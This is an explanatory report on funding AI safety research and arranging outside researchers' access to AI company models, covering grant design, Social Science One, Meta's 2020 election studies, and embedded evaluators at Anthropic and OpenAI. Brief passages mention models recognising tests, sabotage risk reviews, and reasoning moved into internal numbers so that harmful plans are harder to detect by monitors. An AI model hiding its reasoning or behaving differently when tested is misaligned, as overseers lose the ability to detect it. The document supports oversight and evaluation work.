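The AI Safety Fund's second round paid for two projects on systems of many interacting agents, one of the areas on the 2024 list, so company money can support topics that companies neglect. None of the 11 project titles mentions addictive features or copyright, but the fund's calls for proposals didn't cover those subjects, so reviewers can't have turned down proposals on them for being awkward.

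A founder who wants a less one-sided agenda could start from the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from companies, universities and governments. The participants divided technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. They also looked for areas where competitors would benefit from working together.

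A jointly written list makes it harder for one side to leave out a topic it dislikes. But the Singapore list covers most of the field, and a $5 million fund can pay for only about 11 projects, so whoever picks them still has most of the power. A committee on which donors are not a majority should therefore choose the projects and publish its reasons. It should also keep perhaps a quarter of the money for questions that applicants propose themselves, since it won't think of everything.

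### Reviewers, grant sizes and speed

Company engineers make knowledgeable reviewers because they can tell whether a method that works on a small model could work on a large one. But they would see their critics' plans before anyone else, and they have an interest in which plans succeed. A fund can get most of the benefit by asking them written questions about feasibility and leaving the scoring to people who don't work for a donor.

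The scoring criteria need the same care. In its calls for proposals, the AI Safety Fund judged a proposal's impact partly by whether people could apply its results in practice. This criterion favours useful tools over vague theory, but it could also count against a study whose main finding would be that a company should stop doing something.

The British programme gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to develop their proposals with a research sponsor, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. This is a good way to attract mathematicians or economists who have never worked on AI safety. But a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal shouldn't help to score it.

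Conflict-of-interest rules are hard to write for such a small field. If a fund excludes everyone who has worked at an AI company, written a paper with an applicant or taken money from the same foundation as one, it may have hardly any experts left. A workable rule would bar reviewers from scoring an application if they work for a donor, own shares in one or have recently written a paper with the applicant. Reviewers with weaker connections could disclose them and still score. The fund should also recruit some reviewers from neighbouring fields such as computer security, who will know fewer of the applicants but may need help with the details.

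With $5.2 million, a fund can give 11 grants averaging about $473,000 or 52 grants of $100,000. Small grants reach more newcomers and spread the risk, but reviewing and monitoring 52 projects takes much more work, and a $100,000 grant can't pay for an expensive study with human subjects. A sensible mixture would be a few large grants plus small ones with a simpler application.

Grant length also matters. The AI Safety Fund limited projects to one year, which suits a non-profit with staff ready to start. A university may need several months to recruit a doctoral student, who will then need funding for years. If a fund wants more than a third of its grants to go to universities, it should offer some three-year grants.

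Universities also charge overheads for buildings, administration and equipment. Suppose a grant is limited to $600,000 and the university adds 50% to the direct cost of the research. The researchers get $400,000 and the university gets $200,000. If the fund allows only 10%, the researchers get about $545,000, but the university has to find the rest of its costs elsewhere and may refuse the grant. A low limit on overheads buys more research from the universities that accept it, but favours rich ones that can afford the loss.

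Funders differ a lot in how long they take, or say they will take:

| Funder | Time from deadline to decision |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | About ten months |
| Alignment Project, first round | Eight to ten weeks planned; public announcement after about five months |
| OpenAI's fellowship | About 12 weeks planned |
| Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* | Eight weeks intended |
| Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* | Eight weeks intended |

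Applicants to the AI Safety Fund waited almost as long as their projects could last, presumably in part because Meridian was closing. Austin, who works at the grant-maker Manifund, argues that hearing back a month earlier often lets a researcher hire and start work a month earlier. Delays are especially harmful in AI because the model an applicant proposed to test may be obsolete by the time the money arrives.

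The easiest way to decide quickly is to fund people the staff already know, which is a bad habit for a fund meant to bring in outsiders. Foresight screens proposals in-house and sends only the strong ones to technical advisers. This saves the advisers' time, but an unusual idea may never reach someone who understands it. A fund could have an adviser check a random sample of the early rejections to see how often that happens.

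### Did the grants make a difference?

Funds often report how many papers their grantees have written. This number is easy to collect, but it has the same selection problem as the careers of former fellows. A fund that chose only researchers who already published a lot would have an impressive publication list even if its grants made no difference to their work.

The remedy is again to compare proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. If reviewers gave one proposal 70 points and another 69, the two are probably similar in quality, but only one team got the money. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

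Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals and gives $450,000 to each of the 20 that score 70 or more. Over the next three years, the grantees write 120 safety papers, or six each. The 80 rejected applicants write two each. The fund could claim that a grant produces four extra papers, or even that it bought all 120 papers for $9 million, at $75,000 each.

The applicants closest to the line suggest a much smaller effect. All these figures are invented.

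| Score | Grant? | Safety papers in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | No | 3 |
| 67 | No | 5 |
| 68 | No | 2 |
| 69 | No | 4 |
| 70 | Yes | 5 |
| 71 | Yes | 3 |
| 72 | Yes | 6 |
| 73 | Yes | 4 |

The four narrow winners averaged 4.5 papers and the four narrow losers 3.5. Even this difference of one paper may overstate the grant's effect, since the winners' proposals scored four points higher on average. If each extra point generally goes with 0.1 more papers, the winners would have written 0.4 more papers than the losers without the grant. That leaves 0.6 of an extra paper per grant, or $750,000 per extra paper, which is ten times the fund's first figure.

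Eight applicants are far too few for a firm conclusion. If the team with 72 points had written two papers instead of six, the winners and losers would have had the same average. A small fund should combine several rounds, or agree with similar funds to record scores and outcomes in the same way. The result also applies only near the funding cutoff. A grant might make more difference to the best proposal, or less if its team could easily get money elsewhere.

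Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this method on grants from the US National Institutes of Health and also found a small effect. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years. One likely reason is that many rejected applicants found other money. The AI Safety Fund offered to show strong applications to other donors, so its rejected applicants may have done the same. That would be good for research but would make the fund's own grants look less important.

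To compare teams just above the funding line with teams just below it, a fund has to keep every score, set the line before looking at names, and stay in touch with the teams it rejects. If the director can raise a favourite's score from 68 to 71 to get it funded, the two groups are no longer alike. A fund could also draw lots among the proposals near the line, which would make the comparison fairer and save the committee from arguing over one-point differences.

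Counting papers is also a poor way to measure safety research. SecureBio's virology test may be worth more than ten papers if companies use it to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. So a fund should ask experts to judge the work of teams that did and didn't get grants, without telling them which are which. The experts could check whether anyone outside the team used the results, whether a company fixed a fault because of them, and whether the answer was worth having even if it was negative.

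## Arranging access to company models and data

A professor who wants to study a partly trained model needs both funding and an agreement with the company that says exactly what she will see. The agreement has to be specific because "access" can mean anything from a customer account to working alongside the company's engineers.

| What the researcher gets | What she can study with it | What the company risks |
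|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the released product behaves | Mainly bad publicity |
| A model without its safety filters | What the model is able to do, as opposed to what it agrees to do | Misuse, or a leak of dangerous answers |
| Internal activations | Whether the model recognises a test, or represents something its answers leave out | Clues to the design, and in the worst case to the weights |
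| The weights | Almost everything, including how the model changes with more training | A stolen copy that nobody can recall |
| Training data | Where a behaviour or a piece of dangerous knowledge came from | Methods of choosing and cleaning data that rivals could copy |
| Usage logs | How people use the product and what it does to them | Its users' privacy |
| Time with staff | Why the company built something as it did | Lost working hours and careless remarks |

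The rows on models and training data mostly follow Charnock and colleagues. They also point out that outsiders can inspect a model's internal states through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers. A researcher who asks for the weights when she only needs activations makes her request harder to grant. It is also easy to underestimate how much time the company's staff will need to spend. After an early round of tests by METR, Anthropic said the work had needed a lot of support from its scientists and engineers.

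### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort the access that outside evaluators get along three dimensions.

*Model access* ranges from black-box through grey-box to white-box. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change the model's internal states.

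*Model information* covers the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. A company can disclose each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level.

*Time* runs from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

They then combine the dimensions into three levels, meant to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

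| Level | Model access | Information | Working days | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to saved training copies and versions without safety training | Mostly minimal | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities, further training and the safety filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 | Big jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also full view and control of internal states | Comprehensive | More than 20 | Releases that depend on the result |

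More of one dimension of access can partly make up for less of another. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a certain question once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes" at least once, while one who can read the model's probabilities can get the probability of a "yes" from a single query. But some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outside, however long the evaluator has.

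The professor needs only AL1 access to question saved copies of the model, but she also wants to read their activations in full, which requires AL3. Charnock and colleagues found no case, as of January 2026, of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies. That seems right for government institutes, which have already received several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters, but an ordinary university group would first need someone to vouch for it.

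The levels also suit evaluators better than academics. A doctoral student would need more than twenty working days but doesn't need details of how customers will use the model. A broker should therefore negotiate each dimension separately, which the taxonomy allows.

### Social Science One

The fullest test of brokered access so far began in 2018, when two American professors persuaded Facebook to let academics use its data to study its effect on elections. This was just after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data.

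King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe the standoff they wanted to end. Companies would not give the same researcher both full access and freedom to publish. Consultants got the data but needed the company's approval to publish, while outside academics could publish what they liked but couldn't see the data. King and Persily gave the two rights to different people, through an organisation they called Social Science One:

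1. A commission of senior academics signed confidentiality agreements. Its core members could see whatever they needed at Facebook, but gave up the right to publish from it freely or to apply for the project's grants.
2. The commission worked out which questions the data could answer and invited proposals.
3. Other academics reviewed the proposals. The commission made the final choice, because only its members knew which topics would run into trade secrets or lawsuits.
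4. The winners got a defined set of data under a contract that Social Science One had already negotiated. They could publish without Facebook's approval.
5. If Facebook withheld information it had promised, the commission had to say so in public, and didn't need permission.

Eight foundations jointly funded the grants, and the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American non-profit, paid them out. Neither Facebook nor the foundations chose the recipients.

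The main dataset was to cover web links that people shared on Facebook, with figures on who saw and clicked them. The founders expected it to take two months, but it took twenty. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily say most of that time went on negotiating with Facebook over privacy law, getting different parts of the company to agree, and waiting for it to build systems that could share data safely. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had close to 20 employees on the project.

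Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and its own settlement with the FTC prevented it from sharing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but they admitted that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine.

In August 2019 the funders wrote that 83 scholars had only part of the data they had been told to expect and that some could not complete their research. Their letter, quoted in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), recommended winding the project down if the full data didn't arrive by 30 September. The SSRC promised to pay every current grant in full either way, so researchers would not lose funding over a failure they hadn't caused.

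Facebook missed the deadline. In its December *Public statement*, which King and Persily also signed, Social Science One's European Advisory Committee called the situation "untenable" and said that the funders had begun to withdraw. In a more diplomatic joint statement, Social Science One and Facebook described the funders' support as a "planned one year term".

The ultimatum was weak because the grants went to the academics. If the foundations left, the academics would lose money, while Facebook would lose only some good publicity. The duty to complain in public put more direct pressure on Facebook, but the commission couldn't make the company deliver.

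The design did well on the neutrality test when it came to publication, because Facebook kept its promise not to choose researchers or approve papers. But Facebook could still halt the whole project by doing nothing.

### What the privacy method cost

The full dataset of 38 million links arrived in February 2020. Nayak (2020) announced for Facebook that 60 researchers at 30 universities would get it, in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact*. Social Science One had accepted *differential privacy* to satisfy the company's lawyers. This method adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can work out what a particular person did.

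In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that including one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where the publisher chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, a result that had a 10% chance without that person's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

Noise barely affects large numbers. If its standard deviation is 10, a link with 10,000 views still looks like one with about 10,000, but a link with 12 views may appear to have 25 or even fewer than none. It can also bias an analysis. When a researcher uses a noisy figure to predict something else, the relationship she finds shrinks on average to

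true relationship × *V* / (*V* + *N*),

where *V* is the variance of the true figures and *N* the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, she sees only half the real effect. King and Persily helped to develop statistical corrections and free software for this, but they accepted that most conclusions would be less certain and that some questions about small groups would become impossible to answer.

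Noise that hides an individual in a chatbot's usage logs could also hide the few dozen users whom the chatbot had encouraged to harm themselves. This is a serious problem for AI safety research, where the interesting cases are often rare. For studying such cases, it would be better to let a few vetted researchers see the real records in a secure room.

The dataset also left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares. In an addendum to their earlier research note, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) compared the dataset with a representative sample of internet users. Fake news made up about 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the sample but 7% in the dataset, because people share fake news publicly more often than other links with as many views. A researcher who didn't allow for the cutoff would have overestimated fake news's share of clicks almost threefold.

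### Half the users were missing

The 7% was itself a corrected figure. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that its data on American users covered only about half of them. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data included only people who had engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the mistake by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published, according to Smith (2021) in The Independent. In 2019 he had also signed the European committee's statement, which asked for independent auditors to check platform data because researchers otherwise had to take it on trust, but nobody had set up such a check.

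The mistake doesn't look like an attempt to flatter the company, because the missing users made Facebook look worse than it was. Before the correction, Allen and colleagues had put fake news at 10% of clicks, which was too high. Their main finding survived, but the data left out the people needed for a study of Americans with no strong political interests. The commission's right to see everything didn't prevent the mistake, because such a right is of little use unless someone is responsible for checking the data.

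### The 2020 election studies

For the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) tried working more closely with academics. Its researchers joined 17 outsiders to test, for example, what happened when people saw posts in chronological order or left the platform for a while. King and Persily had recommended the two academic leaders, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

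Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from it and had the final say on design and interpretation. An observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed people on both sides.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the outsiders had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner's verdict was more qualified. He considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it shouldn't be a model for others. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he gave his reasons:

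- Only Meta's staff could handle the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen.
- Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it wouldn't let the academics invent new features to test.
- Meta's researchers suggested finishing the platform experiments first. They also expected these to show the smallest effects. The experiments were the quickest to analyse, so there was an innocent reason for the order too.
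- Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

One team asked Meta for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team on the project had a different kind. Even after observing the project for three years, Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. An observer can't report what nobody mentions, but is still worth having and costs little compared with the research.

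It also emerged later that Facebook had made significant changes to its algorithm during the study, according to *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026). The changes may have reduced polarising content in the ordinary feed, which the researchers compared with their alternatives. The researchers acknowledged that this could have affected the results.

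If an AI company updates a chatbot's hidden instructions halfway through a study, researchers may mistake the update's effects for a change in how people behave. They need either a fixed version of the model or a dated list of changes.

### What a broker can offer

In a **secure research environment**, a researcher works in a locked room or on a remote desktop, and someone checks her results before she can take them out. Statistics offices have long handled tax and health records this way. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, think a third party like Social Science One is reasonable for highly sensitive data on individuals but may be unnecessary for other kinds. A more technical version is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where neither side can see the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require everyone to be online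 at once, and that such privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. For a large model in 2026, a locked room with a good supervisor is probably more practical.

**Remote access to a model's internals.** The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with funding from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large models for researchers who lack the computers to run them. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to record or change, and the service runs it on the model and returns the results. The service uses models whose weights are already public, so it gives researchers computing power but not access to any company's secrets. A company could run a similar service on its own servers and limit how much data each program can send out. The professor's student could then develop her method on a public model and submit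 the finished program to the company.

**Company researcher-access programmes** mostly offer credits for the ordinary API, as OpenAI's fellowship does, so researchers get no more access than paying customers. A broker could still try to build on these programmes, since the companies already have staff who deal with academics.

**A legal safe harbour.** Even researchers who use only public products may break the terms of service by testing them for dangerous behaviour, and could lose their accounts or be sued. In 2024 a group of AI researchers and lawyers proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. A company can make that promise today. A broker could write one agreement for many researchers and decide who qualifies, so that the company doesn't pick its own critics. But one company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or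 other companies, so full protection would require legislation. A safe harbour also wouldn't oblige companies to give researchers access to unreleased models.

For social media, the European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms for studying risks to society. Heiss and Freiling report that, in early experience with the law, many platforms defined eligibility narrowly, delayed applications or rejected them without clear reasons. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, argue that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly. A similar law for AI companies would give a broker more leverage, but someone would still have to check what the companies deliver.

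### A checklist for the access agreement

1. Put the scope in writing. The agreement should name the model version, the depth of access, the data fields and the number of staff hours, because "relevant data" can mean almost anything. It should also say who can change the list, and require the company to report any change to the product during the study.

2. Set delivery dates, starting with a small sample. Social Science One invited proposals before the data existed. A broker should wait until a test delivery has arrived and somebody has used it. Lateness should also cost the company something. If 20 doctoral students on $4,000 a month wait 18 months, their salaries come to $1.44 million, and the agreement could make the company pay for the extra time.

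3. Check that the data are complete. Someone under confidentiality should compare totals with the company's public and internal figures before anyone adds noise. For usage logs, the broker could also ask ten volunteers to use the product and then look for their records. If half of all users were missing at random, the chance of finding all ten would be about one in a thousand. The volunteers should include different kinds of user, since the people missing from Facebook's data were not a random half. For a model, the researchers can repeat a fixed set of questions every week to see whether it has changed.

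4. Provide an appeal route. The company should give each refusal in writing, with a reason and the nearest alternative it could offer, which might have helped the team that asked Meta for network data. If the researchers disagree, a person whom both sides accepted at the start should decide within, say, ten working days. That person can't force a company to hand over dangerous material, but should be free to announce that a refusal was unjustified.

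5. Agree on what happens if the company withdraws access. It may need to cut off a researcher immediately after a leak, but it should then restore access or explain itself within a fixed time. In other cases it should give enough notice for current projects to finish. Researchers should be able to keep and publish the results they already have, subject to the agreed redactions, and the broker should announce the withdrawal publicly. The funder should keep paying the students, as the SSRC did, while they find something else to study.

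## Agreeing who may publish, what stays secret and who owns results

An access agreement can get the professor her saved copies of the model, but her student can't publish anything about them until the contract has clauses on who may publish, what each side must keep secret, and who owns the results.

Companies usually ask to "review" a paper before it appears, and that word can mean very different powers:

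- With a right to comment, the company reads the draft and sends suggestions, which the researchers can ignore.
- With a redaction right, it can make limited cuts but can't stop the paper.
- With a right of approval, it can stop the paper by saying no, or simply by not answering.

A company's right to approve publication fails the neutrality test. A right to redact can fail it too, if the contract defines the permitted cuts so loosely that the company can remove the main finding.

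### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies were planning to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

In mid-October Reuters reported that the private negotiations had gone differently. Two people familiar with them said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published on 5 October. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take know-how to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

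Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But with new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

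Reuters' sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, since the company claims a right to approve newcomers. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluator may need the company's consent to publish confidential information. How much such a contract restricts publication depends on how it defines "confidential". A definition that includes everything the company hasn't made public would cover most of what an evaluator goes there to learn.

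Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in a letter in September: independent control of their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

A company can retaliate just by not inviting an evaluator back. METR and Redwood Research, the non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face breach, changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A publication clause can't remove that pressure, because evaluators will still hope that companies let outsiders in next time.

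Even so, evaluators were in a better position than a few years earlier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, all done under non-disclosure agreements. METR asks people not to call them audits.

### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are therefore supposed to see this unpublished information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

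Reuters describes three tiers of access that the company is developing.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

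Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

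Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as things METR's staff can't see, while UA.News lists them as things Anthropic can have removed from a report. Both could be true, since someone working in the office may come across a detail by accident. The difference matters because evaluators who can't see a secret may reach the wrong conclusion, even though they could have taken it into account without publishing it.

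Architecture is the most awkward exclusion. If a company redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text, the design would be a valuable trade secret. It would also make harmful plans harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. A contract can let the company keep the design secret but not its consequences for safety. The report could then state that readable reasoning had become a less reliable warning sign, without explaining how the new model worked.

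METR had published its own proposal the day before, asking companies to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report would describe the "scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. A founder who copies Anthropic's terms should also set a deadline for redaction requests, because a company that can't veto a report may still be able to delay it.

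Some observers thought the team was much too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that big banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and noted that they would see only part of one company's work. John Strand, another security specialist in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

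Krell's objection is a good reason to hire more evaluators, and also affects what they should publish. If six people examine two of a company's ten main safety practices, their report should list the other eight as unexamined. Otherwise, readers may assume that the evaluators checked those too and found nothing wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. This would give a small team a chance to examine the rest.

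### What METR's earlier reviews show about redactions

When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on its own risks in October 2025, Anthropic shared unredacted material, and METR distinguished the evidence the public could read from the evidence it couldn't. They did the same for a review in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the redactions for the public version, so readers can learn something about what is missing from a reviewer who has seen it.

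The clearest sign of independence came in May, when METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's section on the risks of automated research. METR thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size, among other things, and thought the argument overlooked an important way AI research could speed up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept this verdict. It applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

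So Anthropic has let METR publish criticism of its reasoning. That is a real test, but an easier one than letting METR reveal an incident the company would rather keep quiet. Readers also can't tell from a list of published reviews which reviews were never published.

METR gave the companies more control in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had less control than if they had approved the text, because METR still drew the conclusions. But a company could weaken the evidence for a conclusion by withholding the facts behind it.

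The contract should protect results and conclusions from redaction, unless publishing them would help an attacker. Suppose a draft reports that a model wrote working attack code in 31 of 40 attempts after researchers trained it further with a secret method from the company. The company can reasonably remove the method, but if it also removes the result, readers learn only that a test took place. The contract should also let the researchers mark where each cut was made, name its category and say whether they agree with it.

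Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators take a company's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. Evaluators could then report that a particular claim had failed, even if some of the evidence had to stay secret.

### OpenAI's version

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

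The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a sensible reason for this, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But evaluators interview people largely to learn what the documents leave out, which is the hardest information to establish independently. According to thezvi, three former OpenAI safety researchers said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had dismissed all three, reportedly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. They may have a grievance, but their dismissal could also make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell an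 assessor.

The other agreements have different terms. Transluce can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Readers can therefore infer little about what someone can publish from the title "embedded evaluator".

### What a university group could expect

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a university group as an evaluator. The closest academic precedents come from social media. Social Science One's researchers could publish without Facebook's approval, and the academics in the 2020 election studies had the final say on interpretation, but both groups had far less access than employees.

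A university group that had never worked with Anthropic would presumably start in the first tier, where it would need approval to publish. Many universities refuse such terms. Universities in the United States also have a legal reason to refuse, because export control rules exempt research that scientists are free to publish. If a sponsor can veto publication, the university may lose this exemption and have to restrict which foreign students can work on the project. The tier meant for newcomers therefore suits consultancies much better than doctoral students.

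An intermediary could help by earning second-tier terms itself and then bringing in academics, who would publish under its rights. Alternatively, it could negotiate a way for a group to move up to the second tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. A contract could make such a move the default, so that after one report that respected the confidentiality rules, the group would move to the second tier unless the company gave a written reason against it.

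### Thirty days, or whenever the company replies

The difference between a right to comment and a right of approval is easiest to see with a deadline. Suppose, using invented dates, that the professor's student finishes her paper on 25 March and conference submissions close on 15 May. Under the first contract, the company has 30 days to comment and ask for redactions, and an agreed arbiter settles any dispute within ten working days. Under the second, she can't submit until the company approves.

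| Date | 30-day comment period | Open-ended approval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | She sends the draft | She sends the draft |
| 24 April | The company asks for two redactions; she accepts one and disputes the other | No reply, because the reviewer is busy with a product launch |
| 8 May | The arbiter decides; she posts the paper online | Still no reply |
| 15 May | She submits on time | She misses the deadline |
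| 12 June | Reviewers are reading the paper | The company asks for changes |
| 26 June | | She sends a new draft |
| 7 August | | The company approves; she posts the paper online |
| 25 September | | She submits to the next suitable conference |

Even if nobody at the company objects to the student's findings, the second contract delays the paper's public release by 13 weeks and its submission by 19 weeks. By the time she submits it, the company may have replaced the model, and reviewers may ask why she studied an old one.

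The 30-day clause should state that the period starts when the company receives the draft and that silence counts as consent. If the researchers revise the paper, the company should get perhaps five working days to review the new passages, rather than another 30 days for the whole paper. Otherwise it could keep restarting the 30 days by sending comments on the last day.

A dangerous flaw may need a longer delay before publication. In computer security, researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a vulnerability before they publish the details. An AI contract can allow the same delay, but it should have an end date and apply only to details that an attacker could use.

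### Keeping other people's secrets

Researchers have a better case for generous publication rights if the company trusts them to keep the rest confidential. According to a February 2026 description of its rules, METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only people working on an evaluation can see the model's answers.

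New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, rooms with thin walls, and bets on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside information. They shouldn't even confirm that METR doesn't have access to a model, because someone who hears "no" about three companies can make a good guess about the fourth.

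METR's staff also may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. They can point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communication they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to a certain capability. This protects the companies, but some of the best-informed people in the field can't warn the public informally, which makes their published reports more important.

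Even strict rules don't remove the risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

A university department with visiting students and open seminars would struggle to run such a system. The intermediary should therefore keep the confidential material in its own secure research environment, so that the department never holds it. The student should plan a thesis that her examiners can assess without the confidential parts. The contract should also say when ordinary secrets expire, for example once the company has published them or after three years, so that researchers aren't still barred from discussing a model long after the company has withdrawn it.

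Researchers also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees them, it can train its next model to answer them, and a good score will no longer mean much. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that external evaluation needs privacy on both sides, and finds that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly. This is a practical concern because METR's staff at Anthropic work on Anthropic's hardware. A contract should state who can read the logs of an evaluator's computer and forbid the company from training on the evaluator's tests.

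Some information should stay secret even if the company is willing to publish it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. According to a UK AISI summary, it also allows "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as test questions about biological weapons or new ways round a model's safeguards. Because these details could endanger the public, specialists should decide what to withhold, and they should be independent because a company might be too willing to call an embarrassing result dangerous.

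### How drug companies shared questions without revealing them

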